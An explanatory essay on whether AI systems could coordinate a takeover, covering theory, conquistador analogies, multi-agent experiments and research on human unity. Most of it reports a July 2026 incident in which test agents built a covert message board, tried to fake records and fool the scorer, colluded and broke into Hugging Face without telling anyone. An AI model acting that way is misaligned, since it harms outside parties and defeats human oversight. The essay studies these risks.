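*Proof of Collusion*, a post on this result, stresses that the two programs don't need similar designs or goals to cooperate. If advanced AIs could cooperate this way, even AIs from rival companies might collude. The post warns that this could undermine safety methods in which AIs debate and point out flaws in each other's reasoning, because the debaters might agree not to mention some flaws.

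But the programs in the proof are a few lines long, whereas a large AI model contains billions of numbers. Nobody knows how to prove from these numbers what the model will do in a new situation. One sceptic compared the idea to people coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans. An AI would also have to check that its partner was really running the code it had shown. Future AIs may become much better at this, but the theorem gives no reason to think they will.

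### Cooperation between similar reasoners

Two copies of an AI system facing a prisoner's dilemma may be able to cooperate without reading each other's code. If they are certain to make the same choice, either both cooperate or both betray, and both prefer mutual cooperation. Some decision theories, usually called logical decision theories, recommend cooperating in this case even if the copies can't communicate.

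The argument might also apply to AIs that are not copies of each other. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* gives the reasoning: poor thinkers go wrong in different ways, but thinkers reason more alike as they improve, so very intelligent AIs could treat each other's decisions as linked to their own. The post presents this as plausible but not necessary for hostile AIs to become allies.

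Similar reasoning leads to similar choices only if the AIs are in similar positions, and a real plot would rarely be as symmetrical as the prisoner's dilemma. An AI that ran a country's air defences and one that did a company's accounts would risk and contribute different things, so one might sensibly join while the other reported it. Barnett adds that the main obstacle to coordination is synchronising communication and effort without waste, not decision theory. He thinks this is why large organisations become inefficient. A group of 1,000 agents contains almost 500,000 pairs, and even agents that all wanted the same thing would have to work out who should do what.

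Yudkowsky thinks it is foolish to rely on such obstacles. In a forum exchange with Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, he argued that if twenty AIs much smarter than people could all do better by cooperating, people should not expect to set up incentives that stop them. Drexler replied that dismissing promising ways to control AI on these grounds would require something like a theorem. Yudkowsky didn't expect a proof, and accepted that weaker AIs might fail to cooperate, but he asked how those would protect anyone from stronger AIs six months later. Drexler proposed using the weaker systems to design and build defences first, so that whatever later AIs planned would have limited effect.

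Another participant asked why AIs with different goals would cooperate with each other rather than with people, as long as people had some power. Yudkowsky answered that the AIs could predict each other well enough to make cooperation safe, while people couldn't predict the AIs. If he is right, AIs would have an advantage even over people who wanted to bargain with them. Yet people often use deposits, contracts and courts to do business with strangers they can't predict. AIs might accept similar arrangements from people, at least while people could still enforce them.

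### Tools that help people check AIs

A commenter replying to Karnofsky made the more general objection that they had not seen a proposed way for AIs to trust each other that wouldn't also help people oversee or align them. If AIs plot by email, for example, a person can pretend to be an AI and ask about the plan, and the company that runs the mail server can read the messages. If AIs can inspect one another's networks for signs of betrayal, people can use the same tools to look for a plot.

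The commenter concludes that the difficulty of creating trust between AIs is linked to the difficulty of alignment. Many takeover stories treat the two as separate. In these stories, people learn almost nothing about what their AIs want, while the AIs learn enough about each other to risk everything on a joint revolt. This is possible, but a story needs to explain how it came about.

This is a strong objection to code-reading and to most kinds of merging. It is weaker when the AIs are copies, because a copy can judge its partner partly from what it knows about itself. People can't judge an AI this way, but they can test copies of it. A developer can put thousands of instances into staged situations, invite each to join an invented plot, and count how many report it. An AI planning a real plot then has to allow for the possibility that an invitation it received, or a partner it found, is part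 of a test.

The link between trust and oversight makes a secret alliance harder, but the objection also depends on people getting the tools in time and using them. If AIs do most of the research, they may develop ways to verify one another before people know such methods exist. Companies may also decide that constant testing is too slow or expensive.

### Barnett on timing

Barnett accepts that AIs may eventually coordinate much better than people, but he disputes how soon. He treats coordination as an ability that comes in degrees and expects it to improve gradually. If so, power would become concentrated in groups of AIs step by step, and people would notice some of the harm early and could pull back if it became too great.

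Barnett expects people to hand over control of the world when AIs coordinate only modestly better than humans, and still "very far below perfect". AIs that coordinate flawlessly would therefore arrive only after people were no longer in charge. He would leave that problem to "our smarter descendants", who would know more about it.

A takeover wouldn't need flawless coordination, which weakens this argument. Armies and political parties have seized countries despite rivalries and informers. AIs that coordinated only modestly better than people might succeed if they were also numerous and controlled important machinery. If coordination improves gradually, it won't suddenly become perfect, but it could still reach a dangerous level before the handover.

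People may also notice the harm and fail to act, as they did for decades with climate change. The change could also be sudden even if AI abilities grew slowly. Another participant in the discussion argued that AIs with a temporary advantage might strike quickly, because people could soon use AI to solve alignment and end that advantage. Barnett replied that this treats misaligned AIs as one group, which he disputes. He was more concerned that AIs might unite over shared grievances if the law gave them no legitimate way to use their growing power. He thinks people would probably try to prevent this, and favours giving AIs legal rights.

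One critic asked how Barnett knew that the problem would still have a solution after the handover. Barnett said he didn't know, but thought that a problem that is neither imminent nor clearly inevitable is usually better left to smarter agents with more information. That advice is sensible for many problems but less reassuring here, because the smarter agents might be the ones coordinating.

### Conquerors who fought each other

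All of this assumes that AIs would need to coordinate well to win. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) questioned that assumption in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. He pointed out that small groups of Spanish and Portuguese soldiers conquered huge territories in the sixteenth century while "busy infighting and backstabbing each other", and concluded that AIs could take over the world even while competing fiercely.

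Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, against the orders of the governor of Cuba. The next year, the governor sent a force about twice that size under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest him. Cortés left some of his men in the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, marched to the coast, defeated Narváez in a surprise attack and added the survivors to his own army.

Cortés's expedition nearly ended in disaster. While he was away, the men he left behind massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. The Spaniards soon had to flee at night with heavy losses. They survived largely because Tlaxcala, a state hostile to the Aztecs, took them in. By Kokotajlo's account, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies for the final assault in 1521.

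Most of the people who defeated the Aztecs were their neighbours. In the discussion after a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo put the native share of Cortés's army at 98%. In the talk itself, he described conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle. Another participant added that native states had sought allies against each other, and that the Spanish at first ruled mainly through local elites. Spanish accounts can obscure this. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, an article in a student history journal, notes that they present the conquest as a just war and treat the native population as childlike. Writers who did that were unlikely to give native leaders full credit for their strategy.

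A longer conflict divided the conquerors of Peru. Francisco Pizarro arrived in 1532 with 168 soldiers, just as a civil war between two Inca brothers was ending, and captured the winner, Atahualpa. Pizarro later fell out with his partner, Diego de Almagro, over who should have the city of Cuzco. Pizarro's side defeated and executed Almagro in 1538, and Almagro's supporters murdered Pizarro in 1541.

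The Incas had a chance to exploit this division. Manco Inca, whom the Spanish had installed as a puppet ruler, had rebelled and besieged Cuzco in 1536. Almagro tried to reach an agreement with him before fighting Pizarro's brothers, but the talks failed. Manco later sheltered some of Almagro's defeated supporters, who then murdered him, apparently in the hope of a royal pardon. An Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572, so Spanish infighting may have slowed the conquest but didn't reverse it.

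Barnett objected that smallpox and other Old World diseases did more than technology or strategy to defeat the Aztecs and Incas. Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests might require a time of chaos, but withdrew it after reading more history. His best counterexample is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513 without the help of an epidemic. But Albuquerque wanted ports rather than whole empires, so his success is less like a world takeover.

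The sample is also selective, because all three conquerors succeeded. When someone asked about failures, Kokotajlo said that perhaps six to twelve expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and often starved. Narváez led about 300 men into the interior of Florida in 1528, and only four survived.

The history of the conquistadors shows that invaders can win without being united in every way. Their victims can be more divided, and rival invaders can each prefer conquest to an alliance with the people they are invading. Kokotajlo says the conquistadors were presumably "united in the ways that mattered". They shared a king who could pardon or punish them, and when they fought each other, soldiers on the losing side could often join the winners. Rival AIs with different owners might have no such common authority.

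The conquistadors also had no need to keep their existence secret, and their opponents hadn't built them and couldn't switch them off. An AI that starts on people's computers is in a much weaker position until it escapes or gains powerful human allies. *Cortes AI risk and the dynamics of competing conquerors* lists other assumptions behind the analogy, including that alignment fails and that some AIs expect to lose ground to their rivals. An AI that expects to lose ground might attack early and alone, much as Cortés hurried inland before the governor could stop him. Competition between AIs would then make a joint takeover less likely but an individual attempt more likely.

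## How groups of AI agents behave in experiments and in real incidents

Cortés and Pizarro are a distant comparison for software, and there is now more direct evidence. Researchers have put AI agents built on language models into games with fixed rules and given them shared tasks. Companies and hobbyists also run agents in much larger numbers. In July 2026, about 700 of these agents attacked a company together, though no one had told them to.

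### Cooperation games

Many of the experiments use games called social dilemmas, such as the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. In the public goods game, players choose whether to pay into a pot, the organiser multiplies the money, and everyone gets an equal share, including those who paid nothing. If the organiser doubles the pot, a player gets back 50 cents of each dollar they pay in when the group has four players, and about three cents when it has 64. Each player does better by keeping their money, though they would all double it if everyone paid.

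Recent models tend to act selfishly in games played only once. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found this across four dilemmas, whether or not the models reasoned before choosing. Some theorists expect very intelligent AIs to cooperate even in such games because such AIs would reason alike, but current models don't seem to do so by default.

The study then compared four ways of encouraging cooperation: having players meet repeatedly, showing them each other's reputations, letting them hand their decisions to a mediator, and letting them agree on contracts that paid them according to the outcome. Contracts and mediators worked best among capable models. Repeated play worked far less well when partners kept changing.

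These results partly support critics who think AIs would struggle to trust each other. Software enforces the contracts in a game, but AIs plotting a takeover would have no court to enforce theirs and would need something like the staged replacement in *AI 2027*. The results also suggest, however, that AIs that deal with the same partners repeatedly would cooperate more easily than strangers.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) found that larger groups did worse. It took strategies that language models had produced for three dilemma games and simulated players copying whichever strategies earned the most. In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over in all three games and earnings collapsed. In groups of four, cooperation partly survived in two of the games if successful groups could also displace unsuccessful ones. The players were anonymous, had only two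 possible moves and kept to fixed strategies, so the simulation doesn't show what agents would do if they could talk.

### Copies and mixed groups

The choice of model also makes a large difference. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared agents playing a repeated dilemma on a network with people who had done the same. Groups of agents could match the overall pattern of human cooperation even though individual agents followed different rules from people. Cooperation varied markedly between model families, and between variants of closely related models whose alignment the researchers had altered. Barnett expects developers to adapt each model into many versions, and this result suggests that such versions won't always behave as one.

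*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) compares groups of copies with mixed groups more directly. It uses a game that researchers devised to study climate policy. In the original version, which Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran with students in 2008, six players each started with €40 and contributed €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's contributions reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If not, they risked losing all of it.

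A fair share in that game is €2 a round. If five players pay exactly this and the sixth stops in the last round, the group has €118 and fails. Mixed groups of models often failed in this way, although a group that had been overpaying could still succeed when one player stopped at the end.

Groups of copies are harder to interpret. If every copy contributes its fair share, the group succeeds whether the copies are responding to the risk or just following a habit, so its success doesn't show which they are doing. The difference would matter in a conflict, because a habit that works in one game may fail when the stakes change.

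AIs with competing goals can also cooperate at someone else's expense. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which agents in competitive markets colluded and divided the market without being told to. Rival AIs that conspired against people would be doing something similar. But companies that divide a market can usually see whether a rival is keeping to its part and retaliate later if it isn't, while a revolt may offer only one attempt.

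### Agents that ignored each other on Moltbook

Agents on the same side can still fail because they organise themselves badly. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri, Melissa Pan and colleagues studied teams of agents working on tasks such as programming, and sorted their failures into 14 kinds. Some teams had poorly designed roles. In others, agents withheld information, ignored what another agent had told them, or declared the work finished without checking it properly. These failures can happen without a conflict of interest, which fits Barnett's view that the main difficulty is synchronising effort.

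Unlike those teams, the members of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, have no common task. They post, comment and vote, and by April the site had more than two million of them. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether so many agents could achieve more together than the best of them could alone. They put their own agents on the site, disguised as ordinary members, and had them post three kinds of task.

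| Task | Posts | Posts without a reply from other agents | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard exam questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | A correct answer appeared under four questions |
| School maths, with the facts spread over several comments | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 17 replies were correct |
| Continuing a sequence of numbers | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 replies were correct |

On their own, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, two models that Moltbook's agents often use, got 7.0% and 15.7% of the exam questions right. The group's 0.19% is far lower, but the comparison is uneven because Li and colleagues asked the two models for answers, whereas Moltbook's agents were free to ignore the questions and nearly always did.

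The fairer comparison is on the 35 exam questions that attracted comments. The discussion as a whole reached the right answer on three of them, while GPT-5.2 alone got five right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got seven. In another test on the same questions, GPT-5.2 got only three right, so differences this small could be chance. The quality of the comments is stronger evidence, since about three quarters were superficial or irrelevant, often praising the question without trying to answer it.

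The maths task shows that the agents were capable of more. Solving it required combining facts from several other comments, and 11 of the 12 replies that attempted a solution were correct. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents' main limitation was how rarely they engaged with each other. Discussion was equally limited elsewhere on the site, where even popular posts attracted many single replies but hardly any conversation.

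Li and colleagues treat Moltbook's agents as autonomous, but a person sets up each one and can tell it what to post. In February 2026, the security company Wiz reported that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents then registered, and that the site couldn't check whether an account belonged to an AI. Many of the agents probably did little after being registered, which would explain some of the silence. There is also reason to distrust posts in which agents seem to plot against people, since a person may have asked for them. Wiz's figures don't show how many posts people wrote or dictated.

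Moltbook is therefore good evidence that agents don't coordinate just because there are many of them. It is much weaker evidence of what agents would do if they needed each other, because agents on Moltbook could ignore posts without consequence.

Lee and colleagues argue that no group of agents is yet a full society. One of their four conditions is that members have their own objectives, which they could pursue even against the rest of the group. They say a group whose members lack such objectives is closer to a "coordinated hive-mind". The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 each started with their own objective, but many ended up working for the group.

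### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 95% of those that later joined the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and nearly all the others ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

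The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and its investigators included Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the scenario about Alex. They spent six days at OpenAI and received the records of about 1,300 agents, including their written reasoning. This was far too much to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, for most of the analysis. They warn that it made mistakes, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and could have misled them on purpose, though they saw no sign of this.

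Many of the agents had an impossible task, because the weakness they were supposed to use could not produce the flag. OpenAI says in its technical report that no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was one of these. It had noticed other agents using the same internal store of software, and it left a note there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent that found these messages wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Other agents had started a separate, less popular board a few hours before PHASEONE10841 left its note. PHASEONE10841 apparently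 did not know about that board, so the idea did not depend on one unusual agent.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, which would have been enough for a perfect score. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI was not running. They had no easy way to discover the mistake, because an agent stopped running once it submitted its answer and couldn't tell the others its score.

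### How the agents shared the work

About ten hours after the board opened, another agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent the newcomer its notes, and the newcomer became the board's most important organiser. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all assignments, and the agents that received them often passed part of the work on to others. Of 30 agents that METR's investigators picked at random, nine had received work that came from this organiser, directly or through others.

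The organiser divided the problem into three lines of work: replacing the programs the agents had to attack with easier ones, falsifying the records of their own work, and interfering with the scoring. A lone agent could not have run some of the resulting experiments. For example, to learn how the scoring worked, an agent could leave behind an automatic alert that would report to the board after the agent had stopped running. Only the other agents would benefit, and a faulty alert could ruin the score of the agent that set it up.

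Even so, agents volunteered. Some acted as recruiters and pressured others, telling one reluctant agent that its sacrifice would save hundreds. This is weak evidence of loyalty, because the volunteers often had little to lose. Many had already seen a calculated flag and believed that the scorer would fail them for it. One that still had a very large budget reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that invented the alerts did have something to lose. It set up an alert for itself, judged that the risk to its own task was too high, and deleted the alert before submitting.

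Most agents also shared discoveries that did not help with their own task, and METR noticed none that tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing. The board was in effect a public goods game, and the agents behaved in the opposite way to what the simulation with groups of 64 would suggest. They could talk, dealt with one another for days, and often faced the same obstacle, so a solution found by one could help hundreds. Such conditions may matter more for cooperation than how selfish a model is in a one-off game.

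The agents also developed rules for working together. A shared file or piece of equipment could have an owner, and agents could veto a plan or ask others to hold off. In one case, the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It looked up what agents had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the agent.

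At other times the system worked badly. One agent gave the rest about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when none of them answered. Others duplicated work or overwrote each other's files. Some confidently made wrong predictions about when their machines would restart. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied.

The agents also couldn't be sure who had written a message, because anyone on the board could post under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. At least 19 agents then began using digital signatures, which let others check that two messages came from the same agent. But a signature couldn't prove who that agent was, and one agent acted on a signed message without checking it. A person who had found the board could have posed as an agent and given instructions, much as the commenter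 replying to Karnofsky suggested people might do with plotting AIs.

Similarity between the agents seems to have made both planning and joining easy. Agents often understood very short messages immediately, although the messages left out most of the context. METR suggests that this may be because they ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks. Theorists expect copies to have this advantage.

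### Who joined the attack and who objected

On 11 July, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for private files that might show how the scorer worked. Most of the group switched to the attack within hours. Over 90% of the 533 agents already using the board joined, and those that discovered the board that day joined quickly. About 700 agents took part. By the afternoon, roughly 60% of the messages and files on the board were about the attack.

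Most of the remaining 500 or so agents were not dissenters. At most about 50 of them were among the 533 using the board when the attack began. Most of the others had probably finished before then or arrived as the attack was winding down. Tens of thousands of other agents never used the board. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use it if their task was hard and they had longer to work, so an agent that could solve its task had less reason to look for help.

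Some agents did have scruples. One recognised that another was uploading malicious data and decided not to take part. A second kept using stolen access but refused to delete or restart anything, because it thought the ethical risks were too great. Another agent asked whether it could email a researcher for access to some data, and obeyed when one of the others vetoed this as manipulation. METR thinks the agent that vetoed the email probably took part in the attack too.

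Such objections rarely changed what the agents did. They often wrote that the attack was outside their task and then found a reason to continue. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The group could restrain an agent, as it did with the email, but agents more often used the example of hundreds of others as an excuse.

No agent is known to have told a person. METR's search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. They decided that reporting wasn't their job or saw no easy way to do it, and some reported problems to the board instead. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1% chance of reporting, as in the earlier illustration of secrecy, the chance that all would stay silent would be less than one in 100,000.

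This incident is a serious problem for the argument that a plot among many AIs would soon produce an informer. It also gives some support to the last step of Cotra's argument about Alex. But it tests only part of the informer argument, because nobody had offered the agents a reward for reporting, as Brin would, or given them a simple way to do it. Nobody had assigned them to watch each other either, so Barnett could still be right that an AI trained to catch deception would keep doing that job.

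The agents also stayed silent without keeping a secret. METR found that they reasoned a great deal about how to get past automated checks but very little about hiding from people. Their messages sat on OpenAI's own computers, and in late June responders there had already linked an earlier message board to ExploitGym, but luckily for the agents, nobody with the authority to stop them understood what it meant.

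The attack declined early on 12 July, when many agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR doesn't know the cause but suspects that something outside the agents' control ended their runs. The attack had also produced little that would help with the scorer, so it is impossible to say whether the remaining agents could have replaced their leaders if they had still had a good reason to continue.

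### What the agents wanted

METR's analysis classified the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
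| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting the program they had to attack restarted | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions, whereas METR thinks learning about the scorer was the more important aim. The two accounts largely agree about what this means for machine unity, since in both the agents were trying to pass a test and Hugging Face happened to have files that might help.

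Neither report describes hostility to people. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own account of the attack, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). The agents still broke into the company's systems, which supports Hawking's point that an AI can do harm without malice. But the incident differs from Skynet's war because no agent needed to see people as an enemy in order to join the attack.

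Some agents came to see themselves as a group. They wrote about their "peers" and "the collective", and some let their own task suffer because others needed help. This is probably the best evidence so far against Barnett's view that AIs will not form a natural coalition. Still, these agents were all taking the same test and had an immediate practical reason to cooperate. They may not feel any kinship with an AI that does a company's accounts.

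### Training and the missing rivals

Nobody instructed the agents to form a group, but according to OpenAI, the research model had learned in training to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The company normally provides a tool for such collaboration. In a few cases during training, agents had learned to leave each other messages in places meant for something else, even when the tool was switched off. They received rewards for work that relied on this. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became much more common over one training run. In May, two months before the attack, an agent had left a note asking whether any other agent could supply a missing file.

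This resembles Agent-3's group training in *AI 2027*, but it seems to have happened by accident. The agents apparently learned a habit for approved teamwork that spread to situations in which they were supposed to work alone. If so, whether copies act together depends partly on what developers reward, and developers could train a model to be wary of unknown agents. They would lose some useful teamwork, though, and a company with competitors may be reluctant to accept that.

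OpenAI calls the incident an outlier, caused by an unusual combination of impossible tasks, very persistent agents and messages that led other agents astray. OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards it gives customers. In its preliminary tests, the usual instructions and software made agents at least 100 times less likely to attack computers outside their task. One of the investigators was more worried and called the incident "a major warning shot" in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

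Both views have some support. Another group of agents might never meet all of these conditions together, and a hundredfold reduction is large. But agents had been improvising message boards in different tasks since May, and METR notes that other companies' agents have done so too. People also often give agents impossible tasks outside tests. Even a rare tendency matters if a company runs millions of agents and one of them can recruit the rest.

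Both models in the incident came from OpenAI, so it provides no evidence about the alliance critics find hardest to believe, one between agents from rival companies. A rival's agent might have had different training, a different way of writing notes and an owner who would benefit from exposing the others. It might still have joined immediately if it had been stuck on the same task.

OpenAI does report one case in which agents running one model helped agents running a different one. On 19 July, agents running another of its unreleased models, which had different later training, found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain access to an internal system. The two groups had no agreement, and the earlier agents did not need to know that the later ones would exist.

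## Whether people unite against a machine threat

Most of the agents using the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face within hours. People in takeover stories find it much harder to unite, and critics who dispute the machines' unity seldom question this division among people. But one theory in psychology predicts that people would unite, because noticing a common outsider may make them care less about their own differences.

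### Robots and prejudice between people

*Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020) tested this in six studies with more than 3,000 participants. The studies started from the common ingroup identity model, which holds that prejudice falls when people come to see former outsiders as part of "us". A colleague of another race or religion might seem familiar next to a robot. *Why having robot co-workers might make you less prejudiced* (Jackson, Gray and Castelo, 2020), a newspaper commentary, compared the effect to the film *Independence Day*, in which people put aside their differences to fight invading aliens.

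| Study | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 181 | Rate how anxious robots and various human groups make you | People more anxious about robots were slightly less prejudiced (correlations of −0.16 to −0.25) |
| 2 | 323 | Read that robots are taking jobs, or that they are a fad | The first article led to less anxiety about other groups and fewer unwanted neighbours (d = 0.22 for each) |
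| 3 | 599 | Rate members of other groups as doctors, politicians or a child's spouse, with or without a robot on the list | With a robot on the list, people rated the human groups 7.7 points higher on a 100-point scale |
| 4 | 729 | Share out bonuses averaging $100 in an imaginary community, with or without robots | With robots present, the gap between White and Black workers fell from $4.67 to $1.29 |
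| 5 | 583 | Write about robots, breakfast or an anxious moment | People who wrote about robots identified with one more group out of 12, but were no less prejudiced overall |
| 6 | 607 | Read that robots may soon marry people and run for office, or read a neutral text | People who read about robots rated other groups 5.2 points higher on the scale from study 3 |

The statistic d gives the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary. Across the six studies, d was 0.26, which is small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who had been thinking about robots would be less prejudiced about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if thinking about robots made no difference.

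The best evidence is probably from studies 4 and 6, which Jackson and colleagues registered in advance. Study 6 also included many Black and Hispanic Americans and found similar effects among them. Study 2 had no neutral article, so the article calling robots a fad might have raised prejudice, rather than the other article lowering it. In study 3, people who had just considered a robot as a son-in-law may simply have used the rating scale more generously for human candidates. Jackson and colleagues suspect that chance or an unusually absorbing sorting task explains the missing effect in study 5. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication.

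VICE's *No, Robots Aren't Going to Save Us From Racism* objected that fighting racism is not so simple. The experiments do not show otherwise, because they measured attitudes minutes after people had thought about robots, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

### Automation and hostility to immigrants

Other research points the opposite way. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz (2020), in *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration*, reported 12 studies covering 31,581 people. Seven used American and European surveys from 1986 to 2017. In these surveys, people who thought automation harmed workers also tended to have more negative views of immigrants. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for political ideology and other worries about work, such as companies moving jobs abroad. Two perceived threats seemed to explain it: competition for jobs and money, and changes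 to the group's values and status.

The last study was an experiment in which participants imagined a company that had to cut costs, either by restructuring or by automating. They decided what percentage of each kind of worker it should lay off. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?*, those who read the automation version chose to lay off a larger percentage of immigrants.

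Both sets of results can be true because the experiments present automation differently. In the community with bonuses, the robots are visible neighbours and no one loses a job. Thinking of robots as members of another group can make all humans seem alike. In the layoff task, participants never meet a robot and must choose which people to lay off. When automation reduces the number of jobs, workers still compete with other people for the jobs that remain.

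Jackson and colleagues suggest a similar explanation themselves, partly because of their data from 37 countries. Open prejudice had increased more in the countries that had automated fastest over 42 years, and rising unemployment explained some of this.

They also suggest that workers blame immigrants when they don't realise that machines took the jobs. *Misattributed blame* (2021) provides some support from a 2016 American survey, in which workers at higher risk of automation were more likely to favour limits on immigration and to oppose free trade. But correcting the mistake may not help much. The political scientist Baobao Zhang told people in three studies that automation threatened jobs more than immigration or trade did, and Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that their views on immigration and trade didn't change. Participants in the layoff experiment also knew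 that automation was the cause, and still laid off more immigrants.

Newer studies are just as mixed. Xu, Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies*, analysed a European survey of 27,901 people and found that those who felt more threatened by robots scored lower on a measure of charitable giving. In experiments described in PsyPost's *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort*, thinking about the threat made people more willing to accept unequal social hierarchies, though less so when society seemed able to manage robots. By contrast, *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind* links frequent use of AI to a stronger sense of belonging to humanity, but this is a correlation and AI use may not be the cause.

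The kind of machine may also affect whether people unite. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* describes a study in which people who saw robots dance became more accepting of inhumane working conditions, such as replacing workers' meals with shakes. Robots with extreme, unhumanlike abilities had the opposite effect and made real people seem more human. If that holds generally, people would unite more readily against a metal Terminator than against a chatbot that talks like a friend.

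None of this research tests whether rivals would make sacrifices to cooperate, since approving of a stranger as a doctor requires none. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, came closer by offering people a real petition. In their study of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, some participants saw an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about the economic effects of AI and automation. Among people who saw no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene, and the pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points.

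The statements also made opinions less polarised, since each had the most effect on people who had started with the opposite view. But people who read the optimistic or balanced statement were about three points less willing to sign a petition. Across the whole experiment, almost 43% said they would sign one, but only about 3% did. The paper has not been peer reviewed and concerns jobs, not takeover. Still, it suggests that people can come closer in opinion without becoming more likely to act.

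### Calls to slow down and the White House accord

After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, governments and AI companies had more serious reasons to cooperate. Employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down. Some of his rivals endorsed the idea, but Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, resisted it. The endorsements were not binding, and a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down while refusing to go first.

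On 29 September, Amodei and Zuckerberg both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the other signatories as President Trump and executives from Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is a single page, in which each company promises four layers of oversight:

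- internal controls on what its models can do, including controls to stop them hacking into systems in unintended ways;
- a team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The promise about hacking describes almost exactly what OpenAI's agents had done in July. But none of the four layers limits how quickly a company may build more capable models, which is probably why people who disagreed about slowing down could all sign the accord. Zuckerberg welcomed it as a "significant positive step" in a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

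The accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it is not a law, does not create a government-appointed auditor and does not set a common testing method. Companies could therefore choose different auditors whose results are hard to compare. The text says it "may make sense" to turn the measures into law later, but *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

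Trump also signed two executive orders that day, which do bind federal agencies. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), one requires agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the other reorganises a government website. In October, he also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, with 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities.

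### The dialogue between the United States and China

A few days before the accord, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). At the same meeting, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

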